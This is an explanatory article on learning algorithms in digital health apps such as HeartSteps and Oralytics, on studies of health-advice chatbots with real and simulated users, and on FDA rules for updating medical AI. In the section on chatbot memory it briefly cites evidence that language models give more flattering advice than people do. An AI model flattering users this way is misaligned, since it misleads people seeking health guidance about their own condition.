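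However, weekly step counts are an insensitive measure of the effect of so few suggestions. At the trial's average of 350 steps an hour, a person takes about 59,000 steps a week. Even if every suggestion had added 50 steps, the total would have risen by only 0.2%. Xu and colleagues also cannot guarantee that their simulator captures the true effect of a suggestion.

### The learning rule

Once an app starts learning, it stops randomizing with fixed odds. Oralytics uses a linear model of the reward, which in simplified form is

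expected reward = baseline for this state + benefit of a prompt in this state, if sent

benefit = β₀ + β₁ × time of day + β₂ × recent brushing + β₃ × recent prompts + β₄ × app opened yesterday

The algorithm starts with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of plausible values for each β, called the prior. It uses data to update the prior to a narrower distribution, called the posterior. It then sends a prompt with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the benefit is positive. This method, called Thompson sampling, continues to try both sending and not sending prompts while it is uncertain which is better. Designers usually also keep the probability of sending a prompt within fixed bounds, such as 0.1 and 0.9, so that the app never stops trying either action.

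In the simplest case there is only one state, and each outcome is a noisy measurement of the benefit. (In practice, the algorithm has to estimate the benefit by comparing occasions with and without a prompt.) Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. After n outcomes with average y,

posterior mean = n × y ÷ (n + 1)

posterior variance = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

probability of a prompt = Φ(posterior mean ÷ √posterior variance)

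where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. Now suppose researchers run the same trial twice, with the same algorithm and two groups from the same population:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the first four outcomes | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Posterior mean | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Posterior variance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability of a prompt | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Run A now sends about two and a half times as many prompts as run B. Even if prompts had no effect, the average of four outcomes would have a standard deviation of 0.5, so neither result is unusual.

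More data will bring the two runs together if prompts clearly help or clearly harm, but not if the true benefit is zero. The probability of a prompt is Φ(n × y ÷ √(n + 1)). When the true benefit is zero, y shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows, but the factor multiplying it grows in proportion to √n, so the two cancel out. Even in a very large trial, the probability is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 before the bounds apply. Prompts whose effect has faded are probably close to this case.

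The rule also responds slowly to fading, because it weights old and new outcomes equally. If the next four outcomes in run A average −0.25, the posterior mean falls to 0.11 and the probability of a prompt falls to 0.63. The app would still send prompts most of the time, although the recent ones appear to do harm.

### When all users share one algorithm

In its second and third trials, HeartSteps learned separately for each person, so a lucky start for one user and an unlucky start for another would partly cancel out in the trial's average. Oralytics instead pools everyone's data to learn a single policy, because each person has only 140 decision points, too few to learn much from when behavior is so noisy.

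Pooling data across users makes their outcomes depend on each other, even if they never meet. If the first participants happen to brush badly after prompts, the algorithm sends fewer prompts to those who join later, which changes how they brush. Standard statistical methods treat each participant as independent evidence. With pooling, chance results early in the trial can affect everyone, so adding participants does not necessarily make the result more reliable.

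*Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (Zhang, Closser and colleagues, 2024) shows how serious this can be. A bandit is a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. In one of the paper's examples, the algorithm decides twice whether to send each person a prompt. A prompt has no effect at the first decision and lowers the reward by 0.25 at the second, to imitate growing disengagement. The algorithm can't know about the second effect in advance, so it bases its policy for the second decision on noise from the first.

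If noise leads the algorithm to send prompts with probability 0.81, the average reward over the two decisions is about −0.10. If the probability is 0.33, the average is −0.04. Tossing a coin every time would give −0.06. Zhang and colleagues simulated 500 trials of 100,000 people each, and the average reward still differed from trial to trial. In a second example, the analysts' model of the reward was slightly wrong. The estimated effect of treatment was positive in some trials and negative in others, and raising the number of people from 100,000 to a million barely narrowed the spread of the estimates.

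These examples are deliberately simple, and the problem arises mainly when two actions are about equally good. But a research team normally runs its trial only once, so it would not find out that a second run could have given a different answer.

Zhang and colleagues call a bandit algorithm replicable if its policies in independent repetitions of a trial converge as the number of participants grows, even in the least favorable population under consideration. Standard Thompson sampling is not replicable because it draws a plausible benefit from the posterior and sends a prompt if the draw is above zero, so it treats a tiny positive benefit completely differently from a tiny negative one.

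Oralytics uses a version in which the probability rises smoothly with the draw. A simplified form is

probability for a draw b = lowest + (highest − lowest) ÷ (1 + e^(−b))

With bounds of 0.2 and 0.8, run A would send a prompt with probability 0.56 instead of 0.80 (the upper bound), and run B with probability 0.47 instead of 0.33. In a large trial, all the draws lie close to the true benefit, so every run reaches nearly the same probability, even if that benefit is zero.

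The smoother rule makes less use of what it learns. If the true benefit is 0.4, the standard rule eventually sends prompts with probability 0.8, the maximum allowed, while the smoother rule settles at 0.56. A steeper curve would narrow this gap but make small trials less consistent.

### What happened in the Oralytics trial

*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) reports that the designers of Oralytics had limited data, which came from an earlier study that tracked 32 people's brushing for 28 days. Participants received no messages, so the data could show how people brush but not how they respond to prompts. The designers therefore also needed advice from experts in oral and behavioral health.

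After a pilot with 10 people, the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. It enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles and gave each an electric toothbrush with sensors. Everyone used the app for 70 days, and the algorithm updated its policy every Sunday. The system saved seven participants' data incorrectly, so Trella and colleagues analyzed the other 72.

The learning algorithm's server went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 participants in November and 24 in January. The team had prepared fallbacks. Each morning, the system created a schedule of prompts for the full 70 days, so a phone that couldn't get a new schedule used the last one it had saved. If the system couldn't create a schedule, it chose each prompt by coin toss. The algorithm left missing or damaged data out of its update.

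Other faults came from the connections between programs. As more people joined, requests for data on app use exceeded a limit and came back empty. Early in the trial, staff checking a dashboard noticed that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. Another program had not waited long enough for the algorithm's output and had sent out blank schedules, although the algorithm was working correctly. The engineers fixed this the next business day.

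On the first day of the MiWaves trial, which had 122 participants, staff removed some people who had signed up fraudulently, but the algorithm's list of participants did not change. As a result, one participant received the decision meant for another. The MiWaves team had learned from Oralytics and built more detailed automatic checks, which made faults easier to trace.

A test of the learning rule alone would have revealed none of these faults, and several affected both the data the algorithm learned from and what users received. In a trial, the algorithm's developers receive an email when it fails, and staff check a dashboard every day. An app released without such support could send blank schedules for weeks. Trella and colleagues recommend keeping the monitoring in place when an app moves into wider health care.

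### Learning or luck?

At the end of a trial, an algorithm's estimates may suggest that it has discovered when prompts work, or for whom. *Did we personalize?* (2023) asked whether such patterns were real among 91 HeartSteps users. Because outcomes are noisy and the algorithm chooses partly at random, it can appear to have learned something when it has not. A resampling test estimates how often this would happen:

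1. Build a simulation of the participants from the trial's data.
2. Change it so that a prompt has no benefit in the state of interest.
3. Run the learning algorithm in this simulation many times.
4. Compare the benefit it estimated in the real trial with the estimates from the simulated trials.

If the simulated trials often produce a pattern as strong as the real one, chance is a sufficient explanation. Trella and colleagues applied the test to 16 states in Oralytics, with 500 simulated trials for each, and highlighted three:

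| State | Apparent lesson | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening; poor recent brushing (28 seconds); few recent prompts; app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Unlikely |
| Morning; good recent brushing (100 seconds); more recent prompts; app opened the day before | A prompt does not help | Unlikely |
| Morning; poor recent brushing (28 seconds); more recent prompts; app not opened the day before | A prompt helps | Yes |

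So the algorithm probably did learn something. But testing 16 states at the usual 5% level should produce about one false positive by chance, and the test's reliability depends on the simulation's accuracy. The second lesson may also come partly from the reward's design, which subtracts a penalty for prompting people who brush well and have had many prompts.

The team also used simulation to check its decision to pool data across people. The average brushing score was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person. The difference was statistically significant but far too small to matter for dental health.

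This analysis was not designed to answer the more important question of whether Oralytics improves brushing. Everyone in the trial had the app, and Trella and colleagues left the planned main analysis of how a prompt affects brushing for a later publication. They planned a second trial that would randomly assign people to standard dental care with or without the app.

The algorithm has changed too. Xu and colleagues describe a version of Oralytics that predicts when each user will next brush and schedules the prompt shortly before. It sends the prompt earlier when the prediction is less certain. This addresses a weakness of the first design, which relied on brushing times that users reported. But the first trial's findings about the original learning rule may not apply to the new version.

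### From a simulation to the next trial

Teams usually choose between algorithms by testing them on simulated users, since a poorly designed one can burden real users and put them off. The simulated users are based on earlier data, so they may differ from the next participants. Xu and colleagues measured this mismatch by retracing the series of HeartSteps trials. The second and third trials enrolled cardiac patients in Seattle, whose walking peaked around midday. The fourth, in Southern California after the pandemic began, enrolled overweight adults, who walked most in the early morning and late afternoon.

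For each stage, the team built simulators using only earlier data and measured how far the simulated days were from the real ones. A lower number is better:

| | Second and third trials | Fourth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator that reuses earlier data | 9.65 | 10.81 |
| New simulator | 10.22 | 8.34 |
| Best achievable (real data compared with itself) | 7.93 | 8.30 |

The simple simulator did better when the new participants resembled the earlier ones but failed when the population changed. The new simulator, a neural network trained on about 1,500 people with activity trackers, came close to the best possible score for the fourth trial. Most of its improvement came from further training on the second and third trials, which cut its distance from 9.60 to 8.43. The team also had a language model forecast how the new group's days would differ, but this lowered the distance only to 8.34,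 and the forecast missed the early-morning peak.

Even the new simulator made people too much alike. On two measures of how activity patterns differ between people, it reproduced only about 30% of the real variation, and the simpler simulators reproduced at most 12%. This can distort decisions such as whether to pool, because pooling will look better than it should if the simulated users hardly differ. A simulator that matches how people walk can also be wrong about how they respond to a prompt. Xu and colleagues have not yet used their simulator to choose an algorithm for a real trial, so it is unknown whether it leads to better choices.

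Earlier data can also serve as a new algorithm's prior. HeartSteps did this after its first trial, which had enrolled healthy but inactive adults. A prior can spare new users weeks of badly timed prompts, but it can also delay learning if they differ from the earlier participants. Suppose an earlier trial yields an estimated benefit of 0.5, and the designers give it the weight of ten outcomes. If the first four outcomes in the new group average −0.25, the posterior mean is still 0.29 and the probability of a prompt is 0.86, compared with 0.33 under the neutral prior used earlier. It would take 20 such outcomes to bring the posterior mean down to zero, where the algorithm rates a prompt as likely to harm as to help.

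*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of ADAPT, a trial scheduled to begin in the fall of 2026. For 36 weeks, the HeartSteps app will send 75 participants activity suggestions meant to improve how they feel about exercise. An earlier micro-randomized trial supplies the algorithm's prior and a simulator for comparing algorithms. In the first week, the app will send suggestions with probability 0.5. After that, the algorithm will learn separately for each person and keep the probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

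ADAPT also models how a suggestion may make exercise more appealing that week but make the app seem less useful, which would do harm a week or more later. New data can correct the prior for the value of a suggestion. But the formula for how useful people find the app will stay as the earlier trial estimated it, because Liu and colleagues judged the data on burden too sparse to relearn it for each person. If the new participants tire of suggestions faster than the earlier ones did, the algorithm could underestimate the harm throughout the trial.

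No one can yet say in general how much to trust earlier data. Gazi and colleagues write that there is "little systematic understanding" of how such methods perform when the population or the technology changes.

### The final policy or the learning procedure?

A trial that randomly assigns people to a learning app or to usual care evaluates the learning procedure, so its result reflects both the badly timed prompts of the first weeks and the better ones later. Zhang and colleagues define the quantity of interest for the planned Oralytics trial this way, as the average reward if the algorithm were learning from the entire population, minus the average reward under the comparison treatment.

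A company might instead freeze the policy from the last week of the trial and release it as a locked algorithm. No one in the trial would have used that policy from start to finish. If the app recorded the probability of a prompt on each occasion, researchers can estimate how the frozen policy would have performed. For example, if the frozen policy always sends a prompt in a certain state, but the trial did so only 20% of the time, analysts count each prompted occasion in that state five times to represent the unprompted occasions as well. This weighting is impossible if the probability was ever zero, which is one reason for the fixed bounds. Simple versions of the method also assume that people would respond to constant prompting as they did to occasional prompting, which the fading in HeartSteps gives reason to doubt.

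If the company releases the learning procedure itself, the app will learn from its customers, many of whom may ignore it, as happens with other health apps. Suppose a prompt is worth 0.5 to engaged users and nothing to the rest, and annoyance reduces that value by 0.2 for everyone. If 90% of users are engaged, as in a trial, the average net benefit is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.25, and an algorithm that pools all users' data learns to send prompts. If only 30% are engaged, the average is 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.05, and the same algorithm learns not to send them to anyone. The engaged users then lose a benefit they had in the trial, although they respond to prompts exactly as before.

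The reweighting formula would not account for this loss, because the benefit to engaged users now depends on who else has the app. Designers can reduce the problem by letting the algorithm treat the two groups differently, as Oralytics does by factoring in whether someone opened the app the day before.

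## Chatbots that give health advice at home

A health chatbot usually learns about its user only from what the user types. An insulin pump reads a sensor and HeartSteps counts steps, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice has to notice the symptoms, decide which ones matter and describe them. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

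These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so a missing detail can change the advice. Suppose someone types that they have a bad headache and asks whether to take ibuprofen, and that 1 in 500 people who send this message have bleeding around the brain. Suppose also that a headache that peaks within seconds is 30 times as common with bleeding as without it. For someone whose headache began that way,

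odds of bleeding = (1 ÷ 499) × 30 = 0.06, or about 1 person in 18

A painkiller may be reasonable advice if the chance of a dangerous cause is 1 in 500, but a chance of 1 in 18 calls for an ambulance. These numbers are invented, but real users may not know that it matters how quickly the pain began, and may never mention it unless the chatbot asks.

Medical exam questions leave this difficulty out. The question writer has already picked out the important facts and often lists the possible answers. In a clinic, the doctor finds the facts by asking. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 just by reading the referral letter and taking a history.

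### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much accuracy is lost when ordinary people describe a case to a chatbot. They first posted the paper in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. In autumn 2024, they recruited 1,298 British adults online and gave each one or two of ten invented cases to imagine as their own. Three doctors had revised the cases until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain each case.

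Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Naming one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

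| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full case: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant: mentioned a relevant condition | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone, given the full case: chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

*Results from Bean and colleagues.*

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, whichever model they used. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

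The table shows where the conditions got lost. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full case, but only 69% of the time in conversation. Many participants then failed to use what the model had told them:

share of answers with a relevant condition = share of conversations that mention one × share of those users who then name it

If at most 34.5% of users named a relevant condition, they can have picked up no more than about half of the chatbot's relevant suggestions. Suppose a better chatbot asked good enough questions to mention a relevant condition in 95% of conversations. If users still picked up only half of these suggestions, about 48% would name a relevant condition, roughly the same as in the control group, which had no chatbot.

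Participants had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model told a user in Britain to call the Australian emergency number.

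This was an online experiment with invented cases, and no participant was in pain or afraid. Participants had a written description of the case, which made it easier to give the model every detail. Real patients have no such text, but they know how they feel, can answer questions that a written case doesn't cover, and have more reason to pay attention. The models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

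### Simulated patients

Developers often test chatbots on simulated patients, much as the HeartSteps team tested its algorithms on simulated walkers. To check this method, Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in the same ten cases. They told it to act as someone with no medical knowledge, use everyday language and get help from one of the three models.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Both rates were well above those of the real participants. The simulated patients were also too much alike, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

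The simulations overstated how well real users would do, and they barely showed which cases would give those users trouble. When simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on one case than on another, real users chose the right level of care only about 2 to 3 points more often. There was no visible relationship between how well simulated patients and real users named conditions. Each estimate rests on only ten cases, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

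Exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to their users' results, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right.

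Simulated patients probably succeed partly because they volunteer too much. A patient who reveals everything at once doesn't test whether the chatbot asks good questions. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) compared simulated users with real ones in conversations that were not specifically medical. Ordinary chatbots playing the user revealed too much early and kept repeating it. Two simulators trained to talk more like people avoided this, but conveyed only 80% and 68% of the information they were supposed to. A newer one conveyed 90% and behaved more like real users.

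### Newer models with real patients

Tests with trained actors may be a better guide. AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history by text chat, had done about as well as doctors in earlier tests with actors. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tried it on 100 patients who had urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. This version, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept a list of possible diagnoses and asked questions to narrow it down, then summarized its understanding for the patient to correct.

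AMIE's list of diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. Reviewers who didn't know the source rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, though the doctors' treatment plans were more practical and cost-effective. So the results with actors broadly held up with patients. However, the doctors' diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE's, because the doctors received the chat and AMIE's list before seeing the patient.

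The conditions also differed from home use. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, each patient had a single main complaint, and the study excluded mental health problems. A doctor watched every conversation live and went over it with the patient afterwards to correct any errors. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that no doctor had to stop a chat on safety grounds, but that doctors corrected or added to as many as six chats. Even with no stops in 100 chats, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, which would affect many people in a public release.

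*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters how a chatbot runs a conversation. Users of the Google Health app who were preparing for a doctor's visit got either a plain chatbot or a structured one, which was instructed to gather background, explain what to expect and draw up a list of questions. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Afterwards, 73.8% of users with the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% with the plain one. Doctors who reviewed completed chats judged 67.2% of the structured ones comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of the plain ones.

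This suggests that good questions can recover some of the information that the Oxford participants left out. But the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and it provided little data on whether the preparation helped. Of the 5,960 people randomly assigned, 802 had a conversation that counted in the analysis, and only 59 follow-up surveys came from people who had since seen a doctor. Patients' ratings also had no significant correlation with the doctors' ratings of the same conversations, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice.

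Newer products can also give poor advice when they have all the facts. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. The study used written cases, so the errors didn't come from patients leaving things out.

### What people do in ordinary use

At a public hospital in Sichuan, China, a chatbot had measurable effects even though most patients ignored it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, randomized 12,498 online appointments in June and early July 2025. In half of them, the patient received a link to a chatbot that would discuss their symptoms before the visit. Patients chose whether to use it, no staff watched, and the main outcomes came from hospital records, so the experiment was much closer to ordinary use than the Google studies.

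Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which it was available to them. The logs that could be matched to hospital records contain 1,192 messages from 956 visits, so for at least three quarters of these visits the patient sent only one message. A chatbot that relies on asking patients follow-up questions would rarely have received a reply.

Even so, access to the chatbot cut the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. If the link affected only people who used the chatbot, prescriptions among them fell by about 4.6 ÷ 0.17 = 27 points. Both changes were in the direction of the chatbot's advice. When the chatbot brought up antibiotics, it added a warning 87.6% of the time, but it recommended tests without caution 94.5% of the time. It also usually raised these subjects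 itself. Medication came up in 59% of its replies but only 11% of patients' messages.

This result depended on how patients used the advice and how doctors responded, so no exam score would have predicted it. Prescriptions fell mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. It is unclear whether patients were better off. Antibiotics are overprescribed in China, but some of the prescriptions that doctors didn't write may have been useful. Slightly fewer patients returned to the hospital within two weeks, which could mean that more had recovered or that more had gone elsewhere.

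Data from a public symptom checker show how often people disregard advice. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analyzed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, a free website run by Infermedica, the company behind the study. Visitors could fill in a questionnaire or use a chat version, in which a language model translated their words for the same medical reasoning software. The two versions had performed about equally on 120 written cases.

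The chat and questionnaire versions performed differently with the public. People finished 73% of questionnaires but only 54% of chats, although completed chats collected slightly more medical information. Among people who were advised to call an ambulance and answered a survey, only 11.5% of chat users and 4.9% of questionnaire users intended to follow the advice. Some may have been trying out the site with made-up symptoms, and others may have planned to drive to the hospital. The difference in intentions between the two groups may also reflect who answered, since 31% of chat users completed the survey and only 6% of questionnaire users did.

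People who say they would call an ambulance may not do so in an emergency. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, notes that studies of self-diagnosis have relied largely on what people say they would do. The Sichuan experiment is valuable partly because it recorded what happened at the visit.

### Therabot

Users have to keep coming back to a therapy chatbot, so one good answer is not enough. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers published a trial of a generative AI chatbot called Therabot. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls it the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot of this kind. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports that the team used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with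 depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, and the others went on a waiting list.

Symptoms of all three conditions improved more with Therabot than on the waiting list (Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025), and engagement was higher too (Cheng, *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms*, 2026). Participants could use Therabot at any time, which *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* (National Elf Service) lists among the possible reasons for its success. But the trial also prompted them every day, and the earlier comparisons of mental health apps suggest that people would use Therabot less after a public release.

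A waiting-list control group accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, but it can't separate the effect of the therapy from that of daily prompts, having something to talk to and the hope of getting better. People on the list knew they were not being treated, and some may have put off looking for other help, which would make Therabot look better by comparison. Participants also rated their own symptoms knowing which group they were in. Comparing Therabot with a friendly chatbot that offered no therapy would be a fairer test.

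Staff reviewed the messages during the trial, so the results describe Therabot under supervision. If 1 in 10,000 of its replies were dangerous and each user received 200 replies, 106 users would receive about two dangerous ones, which staff could follow up. A million users would receive 20,000, far more than a small team could handle. Supervision may also affect how much users benefit. People who know that a research team is reading may take the exercises more seriously, or hold back things they would tell a chatbot in private.

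Evidence from other therapy chatbots is mixed. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review that found modest improvements in depression, but in trials too weak to show whether the technology caused them. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers. A chatbot offered to all mothers may have little room to lower average scores, since only about 1 in 8 has depressive symptoms around the time of birth, according to *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026).

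### Conversation, memory and new models

A chatbot adapts to its user within a conversation even though its model is locked. The conversation is a closed loop because each reply influences what the user says next. This adaptation can be uneven. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that chatbots showed a lot of empathy but did not consistently fit specific therapy techniques to the individual.

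Some chatbots also store notes about the user and add them to what the model reads in later conversations. A test that starts with an empty memory misses the effect of these notes, which could make the advice better or worse. A note about asthma could supply a fact that the user forgets to mention. But if someone once blamed their headaches on stress, the chatbot might also attribute a later, more dangerous headache to stress. *Tailored to you* (2026), a long-term study of personalized models, cites evidence that language models' advice tends to be more flattering than advice from people, and memory gives a chatbot more information to use in flattering the user.

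The maker can also replace the model while the app keeps its name and appearance. Researchers can quickly test a new model on written cases. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 versions of ChatGPT on 45 cases, ten times each. But such tests measure only the advice a model gives when it has all the facts, which poorly predicted how the Oxford participants did.

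Testing a new model with people can be cheap. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, so payments for about 325 people, enough to test one model, came to roughly £730. A maker could afford to repeat that experiment for every new model. A treatment trial like Therabot's takes much longer, and the maker may have replaced the model before the results are out.

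## Rules for changing and monitoring medical software after approval

Medical software of all kinds, not just chatbots, changes after a trial as makers fix faults, retrain models and support new phones. Requiring a new trial for every change would leave known faults in place for years, but without any new trials, the evidence would gradually become evidence about a product that nobody uses any more.

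A product can also get worse while its software stays the same, because its users differ from those in the trial or change over time. Regulators therefore have to decide which software changes need new evidence and find out when an unchanged product has stopped working as expected.

### Changes agreed in advance

Ordinarily, a US maker must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without applying, as long as it documents them. A law passed in December 2022 added another route, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make them without applying again.

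The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for devices that contain AI:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or staff will make it, and whether every device will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker fixes the pass mark in advance.
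3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an authorized plan can face seizure of its product or a court injunction.

Suppose the maker of the back-pain wristband wants to improve the model that counts completed exercises, which now recognizes 90% of them. Under its plan, the company can retrain the model twice a year. Each new version must recognize at least 92% of exercises overall and 90% among people over 70, in recordings from clinics that supplied no training data. According to the impact assessment, better counting will shorten some sessions, because the wristband lengthens them after missed exercise. If a retrained version scores 94% and 91%, the company can release it, update the labeling and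 tell users. If a version misses either threshold, the company must record the failure and keep the old version.

The company would need a new application before the same wristband could guide people recovering from spinal surgery. This is true however well the counting works, because the plan doesn't cover these patients or the risks of exercising too soon.

The FDA applies similar limits in its hypothetical examples. In one, software helps doctors assess skin lesions, and the maker wants to offer a version directly to patients. The maker would need to submit a new application because use by patients brings risks that the plan doesn't cover. In another, software recommends ventilator settings in hospitals or at home. The maker could retrain it for a group of patients under the plan, but changing the plan's standard for a correct answer would require a new application.

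The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. If a maker compared only with the previous version and accepted a loss of up to 1 percentage point each time, accuracy could fall from 90% to 85% over five updates, even though each one passed. Applying the same limit to a comparison with the original would keep accuracy at 89% or higher.

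Repeated testing is another weakness. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tests ten independent bad versions has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The FDA wants makers to keep test data away from the people training the model, which prevents them from tuning it to the test, but a bad version can still pass by luck.

Recorded data also leave out the closed loop between the algorithm and its user. They can show that the wristband counts more accurately, but not how people respond when their sessions get shorter. A plan can require more than tests on recorded data, as in the FDA's ventilator example, where the maker checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and adverse events.

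The hardest case is software that keeps learning by itself. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, and suggests that makers set limits on those changes. The maker of a prompting app could, for example, bound the probability of sending a prompt. Bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, as in ADAPT, would still allow one group of users to get nine times as many prompts as another.

### Watching performance after release

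In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), the FDA asked companies, clinics and the public how they monitor AI devices already in use. It acknowledged that makers often test these devices on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It was particularly concerned about drift, a change in performance as patients, medical practice or incoming data change.

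In its request for comment, the FDA asked which measures people use, where the data come from, what triggers a closer look and how users' behavior affects performance. It did not ask how to determine what would have happened to the same patients without the device. The request created no new duties, and the comment period closed on December 1, 2025.

That question came up in November 2025, when an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had by then authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy.

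Committee members wanted trials to use stronger comparisons than a waiting list, exclude as few people as possible and measure daily functioning as well as symptoms. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot would miss a safety problem, and suggested starting under clinicians' supervision. After release, the maker should watch for drift, overuse, harm and gradual expansion into untested uses. Members thought selling such a product without a prescription would be much riskier, especially if it also diagnosed depression.

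Speakers disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Nicholas Jacobson, whose team at Dartmouth built Therabot, said models change so fast that developers must test them continuously, while the FDA audits their testing. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies to take part. Researchers from MIT proposed that makers give outsiders direct access to test each model with simulated patients. Outside access would make it harder for a company to overlook its own failures, though the Oxford experiment gives reason to doubt that tests with simulated patients can predict how real users will fare.

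Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, said that constantly changing systems are nearly impossible to evaluate, particularly for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that the FDA should examine drift before approval, because it too often approves products first and looks into problems later. A maker could partly check for drift before release by testing a model on data from several years and clinics. But such a test can't cover later changes, such as a new model from the company that supplies a chatbot's underlying technology.

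### What followed in 2026

In January 2026, the FDA updated two guidance documents in ways that let more software reach the market without its review, according to the law firm MWE's *FDA loosens the reins*. Software outside FDA review doesn't need a change plan, so the updates also reduce the share of health software that such plans cover.

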